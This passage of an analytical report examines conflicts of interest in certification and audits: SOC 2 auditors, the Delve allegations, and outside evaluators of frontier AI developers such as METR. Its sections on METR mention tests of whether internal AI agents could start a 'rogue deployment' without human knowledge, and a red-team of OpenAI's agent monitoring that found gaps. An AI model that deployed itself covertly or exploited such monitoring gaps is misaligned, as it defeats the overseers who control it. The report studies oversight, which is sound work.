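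Under two later standards, FIPS-140 and Common Criteria, manufacturers instead chose and paid a commercial laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues argue that this encouraged manufacturers to look for laboratories that asked fewer questions or worked faster. To guard against this, a government body in both schemes reviewed the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, and it could take away the licence of a laboratory that did poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business because of them.

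The Ingenico i3300 card terminal was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch, Anderson and a colleague had found that it failed to protect PINs and card details as the standard required. They asked for the name of the laboratory that evaluated it and for the evaluation report but received neither, although both should have been public for a proper Common Criteria evaluation.

A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade body, called such terminals "evaluated" under its own scheme and reserved "certified" for those that had gone through the full process. Few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference, and some manufacturers advertised their evaluated terminals as certified anyway. Keeping the laboratory's name secret also removed the main penalty for careless work,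 since nobody could demand that an unknown laboratory lose its licence.

The secrecy harmed people who had never chosen to rely on the certificate. When customers disputed a payment, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness or fraud and asked the court to accept the equipment's certification as evidence. The banks often withheld the report, so the customer's expert couldn't check what the laboratory had tested. Someone who loses money through an AI agent's mistake could face the same problem if the company presents a certificate but keeps the test report confidential.

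Murdoch and colleagues also describe a failure that lenient laboratories did not cause. IBM's 4758, a device that stores banks' secret keys, reached the highest level of FIPS-140 after a demanding evaluation of its hardware and core software. The certificate was accurate about what the laboratory had examined, but the evaluation left out the additional software that enforced the banks' rules for using those keys, and researchers found a serious flaw there. CSET made a similar criticism of red-team tests that cover an AI model without the application built on it.

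Ware's report recommended a separate check of each installed system, including the staff and procedures around it. The later standards certify only the design. For an AI agent, an installation check would cover the data, tools and permissions that a particular customer had given it. Murdoch and colleagues would also require recertification whenever criminals become more capable, instead of waiting for a certificate to expire.

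The paper covers only a few products with known flaws, so it can't show how often certified equipment fails. But it shows that a government licence and a second review are not enough if the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and outsiders can't see the report.

### Whether certificates improve average practice

Defenders of certification can accept most of this and still argue that certification makes companies behave better on average. Visa told the House that validation pushes companies to take the minimum steps needed to protect card data. TRUSTe said that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. Some of those changes may have been trivial, and nobody outside TRUSTe checked them. But Edelman's study doesn't contradict TRUSTe's claim, because he compared members with non-members, and a bad site can improve to get a seal and still be worse than most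 sites without one.

The best evidence for this defence comes from Verizon's comparison of companies it had investigated after a breach with companies it had assessed for compliance. Security Magazine reported that the breached companies were 50 per cent less likely to be compliant. Information Security Buzz reported that in 2017 breached companies did worse on 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements. These results suggest that the requirements are sensible, since irrelevant rules would be unlikely to separate the two groups so consistently.

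Verizon's comparison is weaker evidence that certification itself prevents breaches. Careful companies are more likely both to comply and to keep thieves out, and they might keep thieves out even without a certificate. Verizon also judged one group of companies after a break-in and the other during assessments they had prepared for. Verizon sells such assessments, so it benefits if companies believe they work.

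Changes over time give the defence some further support. Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* found that the share of companies in full compliance at an interim check rose from 11 per cent in 2013 to 37 per cent in 2015. The average gap in required controls fell from 14.4 to 7.4 per cent over the same period, so even companies that failed were usually close to compliance. The following year's report gave a higher figure for 2015 (48.4 per cent) and 55.4 per cent for 2016, according to an interview published by the PCI Security Standards Council (2017). But by Verizon's 2020 report, only 27.9 per cent of companies maintained full compliance, as Security Magazine reported. The companies Verizon assessed may also have differed from year to year.

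Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe put the defence more plainly in a comment under the company's reply to Edelman, writing that "Ben's job is to weed out the bad guys", while TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. That might satisfy a regulator, which cares about all websites together, but a visitor deciding whether to trust one site needs the bad sites excluded. If Maxmoolah had cut its 485 emails a week to 100 to keep its seal, TRUSTe could fairly have claimed an improvement, but anyone who trusted the seal would still have received 100 emails a week.

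## SOC 2 reports: competition among auditors chosen by the client

Before a company gives its data to an online supplier, it usually asks for a SOC 2 report. A certified public accountant (CPA) issues the report and can lose their licence for ignoring professional standards, so it ought to be more reliable than a privacy seal. But the supplier chooses and pays the CPA, and dozens of software companies now compete to make the process quick and cheap.

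AI certifiers have copied parts of this arrangement. AIUC-1 includes an audit by a firm the client picks, and the AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page announces a joint AI assurance offering with AIUC in October 2026.

### What the supplier decides

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

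Suppose a supplier has a rule that people who leave the company lose access to customer data within a day. For a Type 1 report on 30 June, the auditor checks whether the rule exists and would work if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during those months and check when the supplier closed each account.

If two accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor records an exception. The overall opinion can still be clean if the auditor decides something else protected the data, for example because nobody could log in without a company laptop and both people had returned theirs. The exception then appears only in a long table of tests, often with a reply from the supplier's management. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, on a 2024 benchmark study, describes typical exceptions in reviews of access rights. Some companies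 skipped the review or kept no record of it, and in some the reviewers checked their own access.

A clean result can also be luck. If the supplier is late closing one account in twenty, a sample of 25 will contain no late closures about 28 per cent of the time.

The supplier has a lot of control over what the auditor tests. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a report can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly). The supplier also decides which parts of its system the report covers. The furniture retailer could include its order database, leave out the AI agent that reads it, and truthfully tell its insurer that it has a SOC 2 report.

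The supplier also writes its own controls, within the AICPA's general criteria. In *SOC Reports* (2026), the audit firm AAFCPAs warns that controls written too broadly may be easy to pass but give little assurance. For example, it is much easier to pass a control that says "review access periodically" than one that requires the supplier to review every administrator's account each quarter and close unused ones within five days. A report with three exceptions to strict controls may therefore describe a safer company than one with no exceptions to vague controls.

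A careful reader can discover most of this from a SOC 2 report, which describes the system, the controls, the auditor's tests and the results. HITRUST's sample letter contains much less. But suppliers share the full report only with certain readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and many advertise a badge instead. Pawlicki says SOC 2 is an auditor's opinion, not a certification, and objects to these badges because they imply that every company went through the same examination.

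Many buyers who could read the report apparently don't. Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, writes that after a supplier hands over its report, everyone "breathes a little easier and moves on". This is one executive's impression, but it fits how companies use the reports. If a purchasing department only has to record that a supplier has a report, nobody there needs to look for exceptions, and the supplier gains little by paying for a thorough audit.

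### Compliance software and referrals

Companies used to prepare for a SOC 2 audit by collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but compliance software can now connect to their systems and gather much of this evidence automatically. The auditors quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* welcome that, but they worry that some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign an audit opinion, so some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says that any five reports from a high-volume firm can be identical except for the client's logo.

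Referrals give an auditor more to lose by being strict. If an auditor finds its own clients and charges each $10,000 a year, it risks losing $10,000 a year when it gives one of them a bad report. If a software vendor instead sends it 200 clients a year at $5,000 each, it could lose $1 million a year by annoying the vendor with its strictness. The banks that brought CDOs to the rating agencies had the same kind of power over them.

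Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns CPAs about contracts that give vendors still more control. A vendor might sell the audit in a package and set its price, impose a deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or even charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, auditors must set their own fees and can't let a vendor guarantee a "100% pass rate" on their behalf. If no safeguard can protect their independence, they must turn down the work. The code doesn't ban referrals, though, so auditors who depend heavily on one vendor must judge whether they are still independent.

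Low fees can weaken an audit even if the auditor is honest. Like Gujarat's underpaid pollution auditors, a SOC 2 auditor on a low flat fee may have to choose between losing money and testing less. The easiest way to test less is to ask managers whether a control works and write down the answer, which auditors call inquiry. Buyers can check the report's table of tests for controls tested only by inquiry.

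Several of the critics have a financial interest, because they work for firms that charge more and lose business to cheap competitors. Vendors reply that they make SOC 2 affordable for small companies. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* argues that the audits will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper, and that auditors who shun the tools to keep the work "hard" miss a chance to add value. Automation can help, since a program that checks all 300 departed employees' accounts gives better evidence than an auditor who checks 25. It makes the report worse only if nobody investigates what the program finds, or if the program checks the wrong thing.

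### What peer review checks

The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and brokers, so its inspections don't cover SOC 2 reports. The accounting profession relies mainly on peer review, in which another CPA firm examines a sample of the auditor's work, normally every three years. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points out that buyers can look up an audit firm's status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database. Just as the client chooses and pays its auditor, the audit firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, subject to approval by the body that runs the programme.

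In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely. Its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on these audits as a risk factor. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its audits suspiciously fast, the reviewer may compare about five audits from different partners with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the auditor didn't adapt the work to the client. The reviewer can then classify those audits as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

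Comparing five files is a good way to catch copying, because if a firm uses one template for everybody, almost any two reports will reveal it. The method is weaker against occasional bad work. If a firm did no real testing in 10 per cent of its audits, five files picked at random would include at least one of those audits only about 41 per cent of the time.

Like Gujarat's desk reviews, peer review may miss invented evidence. If a file contained minutes of a board meeting that never took place, the reviewer would have to contact the client to find out.

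Some people who sign reports may escape peer review. Pawlicki told the Journal of Accountancy that CPAs who aren't enrolled in it, or people who falsely claim to be CPAs, break state law when they sign fraudulent reports, and state boards of accountancy have to catch them.

SOC 2 reports have no published deficiency rate like the PCAOB's, so a buyer can't tell whether bad reports make up 1 per cent of the market or 20. Pawlicki believes that most suppliers hire credible firms and that most firms do the work properly, though she gives no figure. But the warnings have spread beyond firms that compete for the work. In *Boardroom*, an article in the internal auditors' professional magazine, Kelly (2026) urges company boards to question reports from cheap "audit mills".

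### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance software start-up, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 in days, and investors valued it at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its customers accused it of fraud, which Delve denies.

In *Delve* (2026), the pseudonymous DeepDelver accuses Delve of supplying fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of writing the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed a client's controls. The post alleges that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients went through two audit firms over six months, and that those firms simply signed what Delve gave them. It also alleges that Delve published a web page listing security measures at the employee's company before the company had done any of the work.

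DeepDelver says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the employee's company threatened to use a competitor, and that it also added 200 hours of penetration testing and certification to ISO 27001, another security standard. Even if none of the $6,000 went to the two audits, it would have paid the penetration testers at most $30 an hour. A start-up may sell at a loss to win customers, so the price doesn't prove fraud. But a buyer who knew the price might have asked how much auditing it covered.

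In its first reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it doesn't issue audit reports. It said that licensed auditors independently test the controls and sign the final report, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve also said that its board minutes and policies were templates for customers to correct, and that reports look alike because companies use standard sets of controls.

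Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering customers free re-audits. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it selectively in a smear campaign.

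The two sides agree on several facts. Delve acknowledges that it gave customers pre-written board minutes and a draft of the audit report, and offered them a network of auditors. Kaushik confirms that a leaked spreadsheet used to track audits was Delve's. The two sides disagree about whether customers and auditors did real work after receiving the drafts.

Similar wording can't settle that, because two companies with the same standard control may legitimately have the same sentence describing it. Identical test results would be harder to explain, especially if one company had 300 employees and the other had six. DeepDelver also recalls Delve saying that its customers had never failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process. Good preparation could explain the first claim, since companies usually fix obvious gaps before the auditor arrives. But auditors who test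 many companies over several months should find at least a few late or missing access reviews. If they found nothing at hundreds of companies, a buyer would learn almost nothing from a Delve customer's report, as in the earlier example where every agent passes.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including the software company Lovable, had announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one of Delve's founders described as "parting ways", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Neither the customers' moves nor the removal is a finding of fraud. In April, The Tech reported no ruling by a regulator or court, and in May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still referred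 to allegations.

Delve's statements contain no results from the re-audits. Those results would be useful, but less clear than those of a backcheck done within days. A customer might have fixed its controls since the first audit, so a clean re-audit wouldn't show that the original report was right. Delve is also paying for the re-audits, which gives the new auditors a reason to please it. In the fairest test, someone else would choose a random sample of the old reports and look for logs and other records from the period each one covered.

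Companies that relied on the reports have reason to act before a ruling. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that they may bear the legal risk if the reports turn out to be false. The Tech notes that some of Delve's customers handle health data protected by federal law, so a false report could have led them to believe they were complying when they weren't.

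### The AICPA's proposed revisions

In *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), the compliance vendor Probo asked the profession to investigate complaints faster, publish its sanctions and deal with the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Probo competes in the same market, but its description of the conflict is accurate.

The AICPA's late-2026 proposals deal with other problems. The AICPA wants to reorganise the criteria, merge overlapping ones and make reports easier to read, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). It would also add points about AI for companies and auditors to consider, including prompt manipulation, poisoned data and the monitoring of models. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31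 December 2027, though auditors could adopt them earlier.

A second proposal concerns how a supplier describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A better description could help a buyer notice if the supplier had left its AI agent outside the boundary.

Both proposals concern what companies and auditors report, not who picks the auditor. The points on AI could still be useful, because an auditor who has to consider prompt manipulation may ask whether the supplier tests for it. But the auditor could accept evidence that a red-team test took place, as HITRUST's assessors can, without running any attacks. The AICPA is also exploring a quality badge for audit firms, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That might help buyers recognise a careful auditor, but suppliers could still hire a cheaper one without the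 badge.

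## Frontier AI developers and the outside auditors they have agreed to hire

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have so far mostly judged the safety of those models themselves. Six have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company will hire its own auditor, as suppliers do for SOC 2 audits, and the auditors have no set date to finish.

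### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new name for AI) with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems.
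- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider, who must be independent, assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

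The companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement, which names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the in-house team that watches over its models' safety |
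| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have its independent directors meet and check whether it is complying |

A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December has kept its promise, even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company can hire the auditor a month before the standards are written. The auditor may have to wait for the company to write them, or it may later judge the company by standards it helped write. Because the standards are internal, a company can choose ones it already meets, much as a SOC 2 supplier can write vague controls.

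Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

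Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her objection is still sound, because the accord's promise of independence means little if each company can define independence for itself. But she applies it unevenly. She says an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews deserves scrutiny, yet she praises the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, whose staff help clients close gaps before attacking their agents.

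### Who pays the evaluators and what they get to see

METR, the non-profit where AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to work, has assessed several of the companies that signed the accord. METR gets its money mainly from donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

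Unlike S&P after 1974, METR therefore has no fee to lose by annoying a developer. If a company stopped supplying free tokens, METR could probably use donations to buy them. But only the developer can provide test scores for an unreleased model or time with the researcher who trained it, and it can stop providing either.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

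The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR lists several compromises it made to keep good relations with them. It contested redactions, passages a company removes before publication, only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although an insurer choosing between two developers would want such comparisons.

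Any company could also have left the pilot without the public knowing. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading alarming private reports about themselves, readers would have seen findings about four companies and had no reason to think there had been others. METR doesn't say that anyone left, and the four participants it names may have been the only ones. But letting companies leave unannounced had the same weakness as letting the retailer hide its failed tests from the insurer.

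The terms can differ a lot even between the same evaluator and the same developer. For its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit and that appeared in Anthropic's own documentation. A longer study of the company, published two months later, gave METR more control:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Who controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | Each developer's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information | METR, but companies could remove confidential information or leave |
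| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models | METR, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information |

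A buyer who reads that METR "evaluated" a model should find out which kind of arrangement it was. Ten days with a model may be enough to check a few of the developer's claims, but not to look for everything the developer missed.

Anthropic has since offered closer access. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that the company could still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

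Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part, but the operational part is harder for any evaluator that works at the developer's desks and computers with data it can't get anywhere else.

Sharing an office also brings social pressure. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents with nobody to explain them are useless. Keeping evaluators at a distance would probably reduce the social pressure on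 them but make them easier to mislead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If the company's models help build their successors, new risks could appear faster than outsiders can assess them.

The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR* (2026). METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

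Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4.

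At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up, and at 2.9 it would have made nearly three years of progress in one year. The benchmarks alone therefore can't settle the question, and METR also relied on other evidence from inside the company. The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

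If the redacted pages explained how Anthropic trains models faster, publishing them could speed up its rivals, which METR presumably doesn't want. But an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction hides a valuable training method or an embarrassing chart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

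### The August report and its private version

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

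In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

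This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

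METR's publication of both criticisms is good evidence that it is independent, because an evaluator that cared only about being invited back would probably have published neither. In the same way, going-concern warnings suggested that inspected auditors were doing their jobs. The evidence is limited because METR has said that it sometimes leaves out unflattering claims, which readers can't count, and because Anthropic may be more willing than other developers to put up with criticism.

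Without METR's access, the public would have had only the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" and would not have known how close the company's own estimate was. A retest letter rarely gives a relying party comparable information, because the tester doesn't usually see what the client says in private.

Outsiders may still be unable to check an independent evaluator's conclusion. They could recalculate the benchmark trend for models that Anthropic has released, but if METR misread one of the unpublished internal charts behind its estimate, they could not find the error. When the PCAOB doubts an audit, its inspectors can examine the audit file. The nearest equivalent here would be a second evaluator that sees the same confidential evidence and publishes whether it agrees with METR. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on METR's interpretation alone.

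More evaluators would also mean more places where secrets could leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either, but a developer could cite such incidents as a reason to share less.

News coverage can also omit details of a published finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, and its range was wide enough to include a modest speed-up.

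### The conditions in the Evaluator Forum's letter

On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how developers should treat evaluators who work inside their companies. Some of them would benefit from more demand for evaluators, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and AIUC's Dattani, though all signed in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

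1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and evaluators must not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** Developers bring in more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
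3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. A time-limited redaction process may protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding must be secure enough to survive them.
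5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk staff can see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to employees alone.

The letter fills in much of what Desai found missing from the accord, but none of the accord's signatories has to follow it.

A ban on tying an evaluator's pay to its findings is weaker if the developer also decides whether to rehire it. Suppose an evaluator charges a flat $2 million a year and expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a favourable report and a 50 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. The contract complies with the ban, but an unfavourable report still lowers the evaluator's expected income for the next year by $800,000. Bond issuers had the same power over rating agencies. The letter's demand for secure funding would reduce this pressure, as donations already do for METR.

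METR's assessment of Anthropic met some of these conditions better than others. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no money, but Anthropic could turn down its requests for information and remove anything non-public. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic could make redactions only to protect critical interests, but it could argue that its training methods are critical intellectual property. If that argument were accepted, most of the missing evidence would still have been missing.

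The letter's examples of retaliation are lawsuits and lost funding. An evaluator funded by donations has more reason to fear that the developer will quietly let the access arrangement lapse. While access is voluntary, it would be hard to prevent this or prove that it was retaliation.

Accenture's independence may be harder to judge than METR's. Accenture is a large commercial consultancy, so a reader should ask what other business it does with Anthropic before relying on its evaluation.

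### State laws

From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the Act also covers the auditor's access, record-keeping and the publication of audit results. The coalition campaigns for such laws and suggested wording for this one.

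Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. The coalition says AI auditors check whether a developer follows its safety protocols and the law. Such an audit resembles SOC 2 more than a red-team test. It could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without showing whether those tests were any good.

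When the first Illinois audits appear, the history of financial audit suggests checking who chose the auditor, what else it sells to the developer, and whether anyone re-examined its work. A legal duty to have an audit doesn't by itself stop a developer from looking for a lenient auditor; companies continued to look for them after Sarbanes-Oxley.

California took a different approach in its 2025 law, SB 53, which trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, but New York requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Neither law requires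 developers to hire a yearly auditor, though California has passed separate measures to set standards for AI auditors and register them.

An incident report could also help people judge an earlier audit. If a developer passes an audit in March and reports a serious incident in May, outsiders can ask whether the auditor looked at the control that failed, much as investors can question an old audit opinion after a company restates its accounts.

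### What happens after an auditor finds a problem

Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the company's internal team and board committee must make sure that problems get fixed, while the external auditor assesses whether the controls work. This division of labour doesn't require the auditor to return and test a repair, and the Evaluator Forum's five conditions don't include a retest either.

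Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a developer's monitoring misses a tenth of what its AI agents do. The developer changes the software in April, its own team approves the repair in May, and the board committee hears about it in June. The company has done everything the accord requires, but the auditor hasn't examined the repair. The reports go to the committee, so the public might learn only that the company has an auditor.

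A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require, serves as a periodic retest if the auditor rechecks last year's findings. Even then, a faulty repair could go unnoticed for most of a year, and developers may have released several new models by then.

A real case resembles the monitoring example. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several, and also found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that it now monitors all of them. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no follow-up test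 of either company's repairs, so outsiders must rely mainly on what the companies say about them.

METR's reviews of written reports come closer to a proper retest. After METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, it reviewed a planned revision and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them. It advised readers to rely on the original review, which covered the report as first submitted, and promised another review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. METR (2026) had likewise published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reader can therefore see what was wrong at first, what changed, and whether the same reviewer was satisfied, none of which the insurer in the earlier example could learn from the retailer's letter.

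However, METR was re-examining an argument rather than attacking a repaired system, and a company can improve an argument by adding evidence without making its models any safer. Some of that evidence may also stay private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the revised report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

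## Rules that could keep a retest certificate credible

METR can criticise Anthropic in public partly because donors, not Anthropic, pay for its work. Few testers have that freedom, so people who rely on their reports need some other protection. The cases covered so far suggest which protections work.

### The earlier cases compared

| Case | What outsiders could observe later | Who could check the checker | Who lost from a false pass | Whether failures were public |
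|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Defaults, often years later | Regulators, and rivals such as Egan-Jones | Investors | Defaults and downgrades were, but not ratings that issuers kept private |
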